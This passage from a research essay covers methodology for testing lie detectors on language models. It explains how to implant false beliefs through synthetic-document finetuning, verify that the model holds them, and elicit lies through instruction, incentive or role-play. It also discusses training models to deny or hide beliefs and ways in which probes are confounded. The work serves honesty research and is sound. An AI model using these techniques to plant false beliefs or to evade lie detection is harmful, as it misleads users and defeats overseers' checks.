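The implanted claim should also replace a specific reference fact, which rules out some subtle claims. For example, the fact bank for *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* includes several made-up scientific effects, such as a "Steinmann thermal compression effect" in geology. Because these effects don't exist, the model has no prior account of them for the implanted claim to replace.

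Facts about events after the training cutoff are still worth including for comparison. If a probe scores close to 1 on them but close to 0 on false implants about earlier events that the model knew, the probe evidently works on implanted facts in general, and it most likely follows the stored truth when the model has one.

### Matching the true and false implants

Plausibility is the hardest thing to match. The untouched model already favours 350°F, so the false implant overturns a belief while the true one confirms it. If every topic were like this, a detector could score well by responding to the conflict between old and new information. The test set should therefore include topics on which the untouched model guesses wrong, so that the true implant overturns a belief. Surprising events after the cutoff and the model's mistakes about older events are good sources. Researchers can then use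 the probabilities from the two-option questions to choose true and false implants that the untouched model rated about equally unlikely.

The universe contexts for a topic should differ only in the claim itself and what follows from it, but published ones often change more. In the false account of the Kansas vote, the amendment is named "Value the Unborn" instead of its real name, "Value Them Both". In Wang, Griffin and colleagues' false version of the Jeju Air flight, the plane is a different model of Boeing 737. These changes do little harm when testing only whether a model will believe something false. But in a lie-detection test, a detector could respond to the unfamiliar name instead of the belief.

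Tone can also reveal which documents are false if the writing model expresses surprise more often about false claims than about true ones. Words that express surprise were much more common in the *Believe It or Not* documents than in ordinary web text. The experimenter can instruct the writing model to treat both the true and false versions as routine, and then count the surprise words in each set.

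If a false fact is hard to implant and takes 40,000 documents, its true counterpart should also get 40,000, even if far fewer would do. The documents for the true facts should be synthetic too, because using real articles would introduce another difference between the true and false facts for little benefit. Wang, Griffin and colleagues found that, for true events after the cutoff, synthetic documents implanted beliefs about as well as real ones, and sometimes better.

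### One model for any fact in the prompt

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tries to use one training run for all facts instead of a separate run for each. In prompt-conditioned SDF, the model trains on documents about many different facts. Each document follows a system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) that states the document's fact inside a special tag. At test time, the researchers put a new fact in the tag and otherwise use the model as an ordinary chatbot. They hope the model will treat that fact as part of its knowledge.

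Training on documents alone caused leakage, meaning the model went along with false facts even without the tag. The leakage rate was 0.56, compared with 0.10 for SDF done one fact at a time. The researchers therefore added ordinary chats, answered by the original model, in which the tag was missing, empty or irrelevant to the question. They also included some true facts so that the tag wouldn't become a sign of falsehood.

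In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, belief in facts it had never trained on rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 other facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1. Adding more documents about the same facts helped less, with little gain beyond 100 documents per fact.

These figures come from simple questions about facts produced by the same generator as the training facts, and they may include some answers that cite the prompt as their source. The paper's definition of belief rate excludes such answers, but the rate for 100 training facts is 0.54 in an appendix that explicitly leaves them out. On false claims from two public datasets, the equivalent rate was only about 0.16 with 100 training facts and 0.6 with 4,000.

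The method came close to fact-by-fact SDF on questions about a fact's consequences and on rough numerical estimates. The exception was events after the cutoff, where it fell short on every test, apparently because the model had no other information about the event and so attributed the fact to its prompt. The model also cited the prompt far more often in practical tasks such as debugging code, and gave up the fact more readily when a user pushed back. With the larger Qwen3.6-27B, about 90% of answers followed the tag, but at most 20% did so without citing it, possibly because a larger model is better at identifying where the fact came from.

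One advantage of prompt-conditioned SDF for lie detection is that the same weights could serve as both the 450 model and the 350 model. Only the temperature in the tag would change, so the fine-tuning couldn't leave different traces in the two.

But answers that cite the prompt would make the honesty labels unreliable. Suppose the tag gives 450°F and the model replies that, according to the facts provided, cakes bake at 450°F. The model has reported the prompt accurately, but it could still believe 350°F. If it does, an experimenter who labels "450°F" honest and "350°F" a lie has both labels backwards.

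A model can also go along with the tag without saying so, so discarding the answers that cite the prompt removes only the visible cases. The researchers added a training stage that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag, even in its written reasoning. This reduced the citing, but they acknowledge that it could have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without strengthening its belief in the fact.

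Even a genuine belief would be visible in the transcript, so the lies would be contextual in Hollinsworth and colleagues' terms. The experimenter can hide the prompt from a text-only detector but not from a probe, because the model had the tag in its context when it computed the activations. Fact-by-fact SDF takes more work, but it is the safer source of honesty labels because it keeps the belief out of the transcript.

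## Checking that the model believes an implanted fact

If the 450 model still believes that cakes bake at 350°F, its answer of "450°F" is a lie, but the experimenter has labelled it honest. So the experimenter needs evidence that the model believes the implanted fact before using the model to test a lie detector. *Believe It or Not* has the fullest set of checks. It measures belief depth, which is how far an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from pretraining. It tests whether the model uses the fact in other tasks, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations resemble those for true statements. The first two checks, which are behavioural, matter most here because activation probes are among the detectors that implanted facts are meant to test.

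In the main experiments, the researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared SDF with two other methods. One was a system prompt asserting the fact, the most effective of 20 that Claude had written. The other was mechanistic editing, which alters selected weights to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F. The prompted model is a useful comparison because its unchanged weights still encode the reference fact. If it passes a check as easily as the SDF model does, the check may measure only a tendency to go along with a claim.

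### Asking about the fact directly

The simplest check is to ask an open-ended question, such as what temperature to bake a cake at, and have a second language model judge whether the answer fits the implanted fact or the reference fact. Multiple-choice questions with one option for each fact gave similar results, as did open-ended questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. All the training documents were in English, so the model had evidently learned more than their wording.

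But a model can pass direct questions about an implanted fact without believing it. When the researchers told the original model to pretend that a false universe context was true, it scored well on open-ended and multiple-choice questions. A high score on direct questions is therefore necessary for a usable implant but not sufficient.

A stricter test is to show the model the true and false universe contexts together. Neither SDF nor prompting produced high scores on egregious facts in this test. Some models evidently repeat an egregious claim when asked about it but reject it once they see the alternative.

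The reported belief rate also leaves out some uncertainty, because the researchers discarded ambiguous answers and refusals. If 40 out of 100 answers support the implanted fact, 10 support the reference fact and 50 are unclear, the reported belief rate is 80%, though only 40% of all answers support the implanted fact. This is a defensible way to compare implanting methods, but to label answers as honest or dishonest, the experimenter also needs to know how often the model gives a clear answer.

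### Using the fact in other tasks

A model that believes the implanted oven temperature of 450°F should rely on it even when nobody mentions oven temperatures. *Believe It or Not* tested this with three kinds of tasks, which differed in how closely they were tied to the fact. In the downstream tasks, the model did practical work that depends on the fact, such as writing code for a smart oven or a web page with a sample recipe. The causal implication questions were about a direct consequence of the fact, such as safety rules for a commercial bakery. The Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a chain of assumptions, were several steps removed from the fact, like the bakery maintenance budget mentioned earlier.

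SDF models used their implanted facts at high rates in the downstream tasks, except for the egregiously false ones. They also applied the facts to causal questions and Fermi estimates, which mechanistically edited models mostly failed to do. One model with the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. These results are good evidence that the models believe the facts, since the tasks look nothing like the training documents. The results are less informative for events after the knowledge cutoff, because the original model often favoured the false version anyway.

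One of the published answers shows why an experimenter should read a few of them. The implanted fact was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. The question was how much tuition revenue graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance collect each year. The SDF model cited the Fibonacci effect as a reason for the programmes' growth, but then multiplied the number of programmes by students and fees. It's unclear whether the implanted fact affected the estimate.

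To test whether the belief affects the estimate, the experimenter can ask the 450 model and the 350 model the same question many times and compare the numbers. If it does, the 450 model should on average budget more for worn-out ovens, whether or not it mentions baking temperatures. The comparison also controls for any answer the original model already tended to give.

Prompted models also did well on all three kinds of task, so a model that uses a fact widely may only be complying with a prompt. The two methods produced different results only under pressure.

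### Warning the model and asking for a critique

The researchers next added a system prompt telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, according to what it actually believed. This lowered belief only slightly in SDF models but substantially in prompted ones. With the Kansas implant, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model answered that voters had rejected it and gave the amendment's real name.

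This is the clearest evidence that SDF changes something that prompting does not. It isn't conclusive, because rejecting the false claim is easier for the prompted model, which can find the claim in its context. The SDF model has no such text in its context. A response learned by rote could persist after the warning for the same reason. The warning test is more convincing when the model also uses the fact in tasks that rote learning would not cover.

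Asking for a critique directs the model's attention to the claim itself. The researchers showed the model an answer that agreed with the implanted fact, asked what was false in it, and then repeated the original question. The model was sometimes better at finding the falsehood when they attributed the answer to a different model. SDF models usually missed it, except with the least plausible facts. The Kansas model quibbled about whether courts were still blocking the six-week abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed.

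The model with the implanted inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. There is therefore no single answer to whether the model believes the law, and a lie detector would need a different honesty label for each context.

An instruction to lie may have the same effect as a request for a critique, because both direct the model to think about which claim is false. If so, the gravity model will take the inverse square law to be true once it is told to lie, and it will state the inverse cube law when it tries to mislead. The experimenter will then label that statement honest because it matches the implanted fact. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but an experimenter should be suspicious if a model asserts its implanted fact when told to lie.

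### Debate and contrary evidence

In the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns trying to convince the model that its implanted fact was false. SDF models gave in less often than prompted models. They kept most of their beliefs and often tried to persuade Claude, citing details from the universe context.

Some of the arguments the SDF models resisted were weak. In the published debate about Kansas, Claude mainly argued that a 52% to 48% result was too narrow to trigger an abortion ban at once. A narrow majority can still change a constitution, so this argument didn't contradict the implanted fact. Another test challenged models with real facts incompatible with the implanted one. The SDF models still held their position, often answering that the matter needed a "nuanced understanding". Their persistence shows that the implants are stable, though the vague replies suggest that the models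 had not reconciled the two facts.

Written evidence had much more effect than argument. When the researchers placed the model in a simulated web search that returned the true universe context, its belief in the implanted fact fell substantially. For most types of fact, the original model moved towards the false claim by a comparable amount when the search returned the false universe context. Models seem to defer to authoritative text in their context whatever they believed before, so the fall in belief may not mean that the implants were shallow.

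A person can believe a claim and still change their mind after reading a reliable source, so this result doesn't count against the implants. But it does limit how experimenters can use them, because a prompt or tool result that contains evidence about the fact may change the belief and leave the honesty label out of date by the time the model answers.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

A model that reasons for longer has more opportunity to notice a conflict with the rest of its knowledge. The researchers tested this with Qwen3-32B and six implanted facts: two egregious, two subtle and two about events before the knowledge cutoff. They increased the amount of reasoning in four ways:

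- They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought.
- They gave instructions for increasingly rigorous analysis.
- They told the model to think for periods ranging from five seconds to a full working day.
- They forced it to produce a fixed number of reasoning tokens.

In each case, the researchers also told the model to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether it contained contradictions. None of the four methods consistently reduced belief. The model switched between the implanted fact and the truth during its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth if the implanted fact was egregious and towards the implanted fact if it was more plausible.

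The tests stopped at 1,200 reasoning tokens because beyond that the model only repeated itself. The result may not hold for models that can reason productively for much longer. The researchers suggest that current training does little to make models question their factual beliefs. If so, the implants survived partly because the model never seriously examined them.

Across several model families, with sizes from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger models believed the implanted facts at least as much as the smaller ones. The researchers also trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about SDF, the technique used to implant the facts, before implanting them. These models believed the facts just as readily as models without this training.

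### Ruling out pretence

Smith and colleagues describe attributing beliefs as relying on the link between what an agent believes, wants and does. Knowing two of these often makes the third predictable. A dog that wants food and goes to the kitchen probably believes there is food there. It is often unclear what a language model wants, and in a simple conversation all it does is produce text. A false statement could then come from a false belief, a wish to mislead or a game of pretend.

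One way around this is to rely on the aim of avoiding harm, which developers deliberately train into models. *Believe It or Not* used scenarios in which acting on the false fact would hurt someone. A model that is only pretending to believe the fact has a reason to stop, while a model that does believe it doesn't know that its answer is harmful. On subtle facts and events before the cutoff, the pretending model used the false fact much less often than the SDF model did.

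The test works only if a model that is pretending to believe the implanted fact breaks character to avoid causing harm, which is not guaranteed. A model that treats the whole scenario as fiction could give the harmful answer without believing the fact. The test is also hard to apply to the many implanted facts that have no dangerous consequences, such as one about who bid for the World Cup.

An easier check is to tell the model that it can stop role-playing. When Smith and colleagues did this after prompts from MASK, Google's Gemini almost always dropped its assigned persona and identified itself correctly. Gemini was much less likely to give up the belief that it was Qwen, unless the original prompt had told it to "pretend". An experimenter could also tell a model to stop role-playing after a conversation about cakes, then ask for the temperature again. If a model that had answered 450°F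 switches to 350°F, it was probably role-playing earlier.

### Is checking a belief already lie detection?

Smith and colleagues initially hoped that SDF would provide beliefs they could take as given, but concluded that implanted beliefs need the same checks as any others. They think that whether a belief persists when the context changes probably depends on its content rather than on how the model acquired it. Implanting a fact lets the experimenter choose the content, but it is still uncertain whether the model believes it.

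Checking becomes harder if further training teaches the model to hide the belief, because the model then denies it when asked. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect more than the model's answers about them. For example, a model that denies believing cakes bake at 450°F might still write 450 into the code for an oven.

Cooney and colleagues argue that the difficulty is partly circular, because labeling the test answers already requires lie detection. To label the 450 model's "450°F" as honest, the experimenter must show that the model isn't lying, and to label "350°F" as a lie, they must show that the model believes something else. A test set built this way can include only lies that some method can already expose, and these may be easier to detect than the lies that matter most.

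The best reply is that the experimenter and the lie detector can work under different conditions. The detector may have to judge a single statement from a model with a reason to mislead. The experimenter can question the model hundreds of times before giving it any such reason, examine the code it writes and compare it with the 350 model. The experimenter also knows what the training documents said. Doctors similarly use a biopsy to validate a blood test for the same disease. This isn't viciously circular because the biopsy is slower, more reliable and based on different evidence.

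The check that a model believes an implanted fact should use different evidence from the lie detector being tested. Cooney and colleagues kept examples in which the model's written reasoning revealed its hidden belief, and they acknowledge that this favoured the detector that reads the reasoning. Using a truth probe to decide which implants had worked would similarly favour other truth probes. Behavioural checks avoid this problem when the detector under test reads activations.

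Different kinds of evidence that a model believes an implanted fact may not be independent. Cooney and colleagues point out that nobody knows how being able to reveal a belief in one way affects the other ways of revealing it. A belief that shows up in recipes, budgets and debates might also be unusually easy to find in the model's activations. A lie detector could therefore score higher on well-verified implants than on a belief that the model hides everywhere.

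The experimenter must also assume that a belief measured when the model has no reason to mislead is still there when the model does have a reason. Questioning the model during the lie can't confirm this, because a model that is keeping up a lie will give answers that fit it. Evidence from many different contexts makes the assumption more reasonable but doesn't prove it.

Finally, the check must not change the belief. Cooney and colleagues discuss prefills, in which the experimenter writes the beginning of the model's answer. Starting it with "The answer is" probably doesn't change the belief, but including part of the answer could. The simulated web search shows how large such an effect can be.

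If a lie detector fails on implanted beliefs that the model displays openly in dozens of other contexts, it is unlikely to do better on beliefs that the model hides. A good score is weaker evidence of how the detector would perform on hidden beliefs, because those may differ from any that the experimenter could verify.

### What failed implants do to the scores

Let *f* be the share of false implants that failed, so that the model still believes the reference fact. The experimenter doesn't know which implants failed and labels every statement as if they had all worked. As before, each fact supplies equal numbers of supposed lies and honest statements.

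As in the earlier calculation for choosing facts, a detector that tracks belief perfectly then has an AUROC of 1 − *f*.

Real detectors are imperfect. Suppose a detector would have an AUROC of *a* if all the labels were right, and that its scores depend only on whether the model is really lying. When both labels in a pair are right, it ranks the pair correctly with probability *a*. When both are wrong, the probability is 1 − *a*. When only one is wrong, the two statements are really of the same kind, so the detector does no better than chance. Therefore:

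measured AUROC = (1 − *f*)²*a* + *f*²(1 − *a*) + *f*(1 − *f*) = *f* + (1 − 2*f*)*a*

A detector that tracks truth doesn't fit this formula, because its scores depend on the facts rather than on the model. Its AUROC on false implants is 0 whether or not the model believes them.

| Detector | No failures | *f* = 0.1 | *f* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks belief perfectly | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Tracks belief, real AUROC 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
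| Guesses at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tracks truth | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If one implant in ten fails, the detectors are still easy to tell apart. If four in ten fail, a perfect lie detector scores 0.60, which most readers would take as a sign that it barely works, and the two detectors that track belief are almost indistinguishable. If every implant failed, the perfect detector would score 0, the same as one that tracks truth.

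An experimenter who knew *f* could correct for it by solving the formula for *a*, but when *f* is large, a small error in its value changes the result a lot. If the measured AUROC is 0.58, the detector's real AUROC is 0.90 when *f* is 0.40 but only 0.77 when *f* is 0.35. If the measured AUROC is 0.82, changing *f* from 0.10 to 0.05 lowers the real AUROC only from 0.90 to 0.86. Preventing failures is therefore much better than adjusting for them afterwards.

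The experimenter also cannot use the detector to find failed implants. When an implant fails, a detector that tracks belief ranks the statements in the reverse of the intended order, but a detector that tracks truth does the same whenever the implanted fact is false. Removing the facts with poor scores would therefore improve the results of both detectors, and could make one that only guesses look accurate.

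### Beliefs that hold only some of the time

The calculation treats each implant as a success or a failure, but the gravity model shows that an implant can succeed in some contexts and fail in others. If belief varies in this way, *f* is better understood as the share of statements made while the model doesn't believe the implanted fact. With 20 facts, a value of 0.1 could mean that two implants failed completely, or that all 20 worked but each fails in a tenth of contexts.

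The two situations have the same effect on a perfect detector's score but need different remedies. Dropping two facts fixes the first. The second has no bad fact to drop, so the experimenter has to find out which prompts cause the lapses and avoid them. A lapse that always occurs under instructions to lie would be particularly damaging, because it would affect only the labels on the lies.

A model could also be unsure, giving some credence to both temperatures in every context. Answering "350°F" or "450°F" would then be neither clearly honest nor clearly a lie. The formula doesn't cover this case, and the simplest solution is to leave such facts out of the main test.

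### Deciding which facts to admit

A workable rule is to admit a fact only if at least 90% of the model's answers on each check agree with it, counting unclear answers as disagreement. The checks should include open-ended questions, downstream tasks, the warning about false training and the critique. The rule applies to each check separately because a fact can fail one completely and still have a good average, as might happen with the gravity model. The true implants should go through the same process, and the experimenter should fix the rule before running any detector.

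The number of questions limits how much a belief check can establish. If the model sides with the implanted fact on 50 out of 50 independent questions, it could still fail to do so on up to about 6% of similar questions, at the 95% confidence level. Labels with an error rate of several per cent can't establish that a lie detector is reliable enough for the ambitious uses that Cooney and colleagues discuss, such as showing that there is less than a 5% probability that a model believes it has a dangerous goal.

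Combining different checks removes more failures than repeating the same one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 out of 100 implants work, and that a check passes 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures. This leaves 54 successes and 8 failures, which reduces *f*, the fraction of failures, from 0.40 to 0.13. A second check with the same error rates but independent errors would leave an average of 48.6 successes and 1.6 failures, reducing *f* to 0.03. The highest score a perfect detector could get would rise from 0.60 to 0.87 after the first check and 0.97 after the second.

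A second check adds nothing if it fails in the same cases as the first. A model that only pretends to believe the implanted fact can answer any number of direct questions as if it did, but a warning or a scenario involving harm might expose it.

Screening also biases the sample towards facts that are easy to implant. Suppose an experimenter starts with 20 false implants about events after the knowledge cutoff and 20 that contradict facts the model had learned well. All of the first group pass the screening, but only 5 of the second do. Before screening, half the implants contradict a stored truth, so a probe that tracks stored truth has an AUROC of 0.5. After screening, only 5 of the remaining 25 do, and the same probe gets 0.8. Screening therefore improves the labels but makes it harder to detect that the probe is tracking stored truth instead of what the model believes.

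The experimenter should report scores separately for each category of fact, because in a combined score the easy facts can mask the result on the difficult ones. The report should also include how many facts in each category failed the check. If only 5 of the 20 well-known facts pass, readers can then see that the conclusion about stored truth is based on five examples.

The rejected facts can still be useful. Belief generally grows with the number of training documents, so an experimenter could train a series of models on increasing numbers of documents about one fact and score each model's statements with a lie detector. The intermediate models would not need honesty labels. If the detector tracks belief, its score for "450°F" should fall as the behavioural checks show stronger belief. But exposure to the documents also increases, so a falling score could also mean that the detector is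 responding to familiarity.

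## Getting honest and dishonest statements about the same fact

Once the 450 model has passed its belief checks, the experimenter can get an honest statement from it just by asking how hot the oven should be. Getting a lie is harder because the model needs a reason to say something it doesn't believe, and that reason must not change the belief or reveal the honesty label.

### Why the question should have only two answers

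When the 450 model is asked to lie about the baking temperature, it may answer 350°F, which is a true lie because the model believes the figure is false but it is correct. It may also answer 300°F, which is still a lie, but a detector that tracks truth will catch it because the figure is actually false.

Let *g* be the share of the 450 model's lies that name a third figure, neither 350°F nor 450°F. A truth-tracking detector gives every honest "450°F" a score of 1, because the statement is false. A lie of "350°F" scores 0 and ranks below the honest statements, while a lie of "300°F" scores 1 and ties with them, so the AUROC is *g*/2. The AUROC is 0 if no lie names a third figure, which reveals that the detector is tracking truth rather than lying, and 0.5 if every lie does, which is what guessing would give. A real probe might score above 0.5, because the implant may have made the probe rate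 450°F as more plausible without doing the same for 700°F.

A closed question prevents this. If the experimenter asks "Do cakes usually bake at 350°F?", the 450 model can lie only by saying yes. Asking about 450°F as well adds a question where the lie is "no", so neither answer always indicates a lie.

Closed questions mention the reference fact, which could weaken an implant that holds only when the alternative isn't mentioned. The neutral belief check should therefore use the same closed question. One-word answers also give a detector little text to analyze. Von Klinski and colleagues asked for one short sentence that clearly implied yes or no, which gives the detector more text while keeping the answer closed.

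Judging an answer by its first word is also risky. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told Llama 2 70B to lie about whether simple statements were true, and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as its next word. The model tended to put filler such as "That's simple!" before "True" but not before "False", which made it seem biased towards "False". Writing the start of the answer for the model reduced this bias. The model was then often right less than 5% of the time with the best lying prompts, compared with over 95% with the best honest prompts. With newer models, researchers can let the model finish its sentence and have a judge model read it.

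### Four sources of lies

**Direct instruction** is the simplest way to get both kinds of statement, and the same wording works for every fact. The wording can also be varied, as in Cooney and colleagues' prompted test set, which used 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that induce lying. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

A model that lies on instruction is also obeying, which confounds dishonesty with obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues tested for this by asking for sums in a particular kind of bracket, then pairing a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in the requested ones. On Llama 3.3 70B, most existing probes had an AUROC below 0.2, so they usually rated the wrong answer in the requested brackets as more honest.

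The wording of the instruction matters too. One of Campbell and colleagues' prompts told the model to output "True" if a statement was false. A model that complies has arguably only swapped the meanings of the two words, without asserting anything it disbelieves.

**An incentive or social pressure** can produce falsehoods closer to the lies that worry developers, because nobody asks for them. But the model may not be trying to mislead anyone. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which a user says that the correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help them build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then said it had done so deliberately. This looks more like a refusal given in the required format than a lie.

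A user who insists on 350°F pressures a model implanted with 450°F to agree, but also gives it evidence for 350°F. Rewarding wrong answers in general is safer. Von Klinski and colleagues did this with a quiz that gave a point for each false answer, although their quiz also stated the correct answer, which an experimenter with implanted facts would have to leave out. Models may also give in more readily on facts they hold weakly. If so, a disproportionate share of the lies will be about those facts.

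**Role-play** needs only a short prompt and produces fluent falsehoods. The results are confounded if the model is just performing or has taken on the character's beliefs. Choosing a character who knows the truth can reduce the second risk, so a swindler is a better role for eliciting a lie than a flat-earther, who believes what he says.

**Further training to deny the fact** removes the need for a prompt telling the model to lie. But the training can overwrite the implanted fact or teach the model a rote response, and it leaves its own traces in the model. If the model stops using 450°F in recipes and code as well as denying it, the belief has probably gone. To separate the effects of training from those of the behaviour, Cooney and colleagues also used a prompt to produce one of their concealed behaviours. Their "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version,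 compared with a median of 0.65 across the trained models.

For a first test, directly instructing the model to lie or tell the truth seems the best main source of statements. Incentives and role-play can then show whether the result depends on direct instruction. Training the model to deny the fact is better as a separate experiment, because it requires verifying again that the model believes the fact.

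### Lies, performances and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues compare a role-playing model to an actor or novelist, who knowingly says false things to an audience that expects fiction. They say it is unclear how a perfect falsehood detector should treat such text, because one could argue either that everything said in a role is false, including what an honest character says, or that fiction is neither true nor false.

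They also looked for signs that models recognise the fiction. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for the most probable job of someone who would send a given prompt. It very often named an AI researcher or engineer for prompts from MASK, the pressure benchmark described earlier, but rarely for prompts from real applications. An experimenter can ask a model the same question about each candidate lying prompt. The question itself encourages suspicion, though, so the answer doesn't show how the model interpreted the prompt when responding to it.

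The evidence on whether a role changes belief is mixed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, such as Charles Darwin. With a system prompt, the model answered every question about its identity in character. The researchers then used truth probes to score false claims the character would have believed, such as that an invisible "aether" transmits light. They concluded that prompting barely changed what the model represents as true. But the role lowered the scores of these claims less than those of equally false claims the character would have rejected, so it did have some effect.

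Some forms of training had a larger effect. After fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, the model defended the character's false beliefs 14.2% of the time when challenged. After a more intensive method, which also trained it on self-descriptions written in character, it did so 62.3% of the time. Training a model to play a liar could therefore change the belief it is supposed to lie about.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these probe scores. First, Sturgeon and colleagues placed the claims in the user's message, so the model was reading them rather than asserting them. Second, a truth probe whose scores barely change might be tracking stored truth while the model's belief changes, which is the possibility that implanted facts are meant to test.

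*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* instead decoded intermediate activations of Qwen3-8B into words and counted those related to falsity, such as "wrong". In the original model, a false fact in the prompt produced far more of these words than an empty prompt did. The words were rare in a model with that fact implanted by SDF. So a small model can answer as if a claim in its prompt were true while apparently still representing it as false. But Gemini seemed to accept the claim when told that it was Qwen, so the experimenter has to check each prompt separately.

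### The role-play study and written-in statements

Von Klinski and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting any statement that contradicts the assistant's default belief as a lie, regardless of what the model believes while it plays the role.

The researchers wrote prompts for 15 characters, including a conspiracy theorist, a citizen of the *Star Trek* Federation and a medieval physician. A prompt could describe the character but not state the character's beliefs about the facts in question. This is a good rule for implanted facts too. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) each answered 1,486 questions, once as the assistant and once in character, giving 8,916 replies. The researchers kept a question only if all three models clearly contradicted their usual answer when in character.

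They then wrote both replies into the conversation after the character's prompt, so that the prompt couldn't reveal the label. As a control, they did the same after the ordinary assistant prompt. The table gives AUROCs for four of the probes on Llama.

| How the developers trained the probe | Each reply under its own prompt | Both under the character's prompt | Both under the assistant's prompt |
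|---|---|---|---|
| On answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 |
| On facts stated under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 |
| On honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
| On simple facts, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 |

Two of the probes fell below chance when both replies came after the character's prompt. Writing the replies in can't fully explain this, because the same probes did well when the replies came after the assistant's prompt. A better explanation is that the truthful reply disobeys the character's prompt and is less likely text for the character to produce. Probes that had learned to treat obedient or likely text as honest would then rate the false reply as more honest than the truthful one.

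The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data include questions with an instruction such as "always answer with No", followed by both possible answers, so that obedience and honesty conflict. Adding these questions raised its score under the character's prompt from 0.885 to about 0.975. That supports their explanation, but they built the probe to resist confounds they had already identified. The default belief was always correct too, so a probe that tracks truth could get the same score.

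Written-in statements are useful because the experimenter controls every word, so the same sentence can follow an honest prompt and a lying prompt in both the 450 and the 350 model. But it's less clear that the model is lying when someone else has chosen its words. Such a statement can still count as a lie under Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition, which requires only that the reply assert something the model believes is false. Smith and colleagues note that a falsehood detector might also respond to these forced statements.

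Statements that the model generates itself are clearer cases of lying, but their wording varies, and hedging or length may reveal which ones are lies. A test needs both kinds of statement. If it mixes them, each kind should include lies and honest statements, so that a detector can't use a statement's origin as a clue. Hollinsworth and colleagues took this precaution in the parts of their training data that contain self-generated replies.

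### Two stored answers

The 450 model probably still encodes 350°F, so an instruction to answer wrongly might just switch it from one stored answer to the other, without the model ever representing 350°F as false. Smith and colleagues similarly suggest that models trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

Campbell and colleagues found some evidence against this for ordinary facts. In the early and middle layers of Llama 2, some probes trained under an honest prompt still classified statements with about 90% accuracy under a lying prompt. After roughly layer 23, many were wrong most of the time, with accuracies as low as 10%. This pattern is consistent with Llama 2 first working out whether a statement is true and then reversing the result.

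They also copied the activations of 46 attention heads (components that move information between words) from an honest run into a lying one. On scientific facts, the share of correct answers rose from 4.4% to 83%. But the model had presumably learned only one account of each fact, and it might lie differently if it had stored two.

Questions about consequences make simple switching less likely. The experimenter can ask whether an oven that reaches only 400°F is hot enough for a standard cake. The 450 model should believe that it isn't, so it would lie by saying "yes", which is the true answer. It probably has no stored answer and has to work one out, but it could still switch to 350°F first and reason from there. If the model does switch, "350°F" is still a lie by von Klinski and colleagues' definition, but not by a definition that requires the model to disbelieve the statement at the time.

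### Checks around each lie

Every model and every fact should get the same lying prompts. If false implants got role-play prompts and true ones got direct instructions, a detector could separate the two by the type of prompt. Each lying prompt also needs an honest counterpart that differs in as few words as possible. For example, a quiz that rewards wrong answers could be paired with the same quiz rewarding right answers.

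The experimenter should ask the closed question neutrally before and after the lie, but in separate copies of the conversation. If an honest answer stayed in the transcript, anyone could spot the lie by comparing the two answers. To ask the question afterwards, the experimenter continues a copy of the conversation with a message that the exercise is over. If the 450 model returns to 450°F, the prompt has not permanently changed its belief. If it still answers 350°F, it may still be playing the role or its belief may have changed, and in either case the experimenter can't safely label the earlier answer a lie.

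Since a later return to 450°F doesn't show what the model believed during the lie, the experimenter can use a prompt that tells it to lie to only one person. For example, the prompt might tell the model to mislead a customer about the temperature but keep helping the bakery. In a copy of the conversation, with the prompt still in force, the bakery then asks for code to control the oven. If the model tells the customer 350°F and writes 450 into the code, it is still relying on the implanted fact while it lies.

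### A collection plan for 20 false and 20 true implants

The plan needs 20 topics whose false and true versions have both passed the belief checks. The experimenter will need to start with more, because some implants will fail. The experimenter trains two copies of the model. Copy A gets the false version of topics 1 to 10 and the true version of topics 11 to 20, and copy B gets the reverse. Each copy then has ten false and ten true implants, and only one copy believes the truth about each topic.

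Every topic has two yes-or-no questions, one about each version of the fact. Before using any lying prompt, the experimenter asks every copy each question ten times in neutral terms, for a total of 800 answers. At least nine out of ten answers must agree with the implant.

Each of the six lying prompts (two direct instructions, two incentives and two roles) has an honest counterpart, which makes 12 prompts. Each copy answers both questions on every topic once under each prompt. The 40 implants therefore produce 40 × 2 × 12 = 960 statements, spread evenly over the eight cases.

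| Kind of statement | Implants | Prompts | Says yes | Says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere truth | 20 true | 6 honest | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| False lie | 20 true | 6 lying | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Sincere falsehood | 20 false | 6 honest | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| True lie | 20 false | 6 lying | 120 | 120 | 240 |

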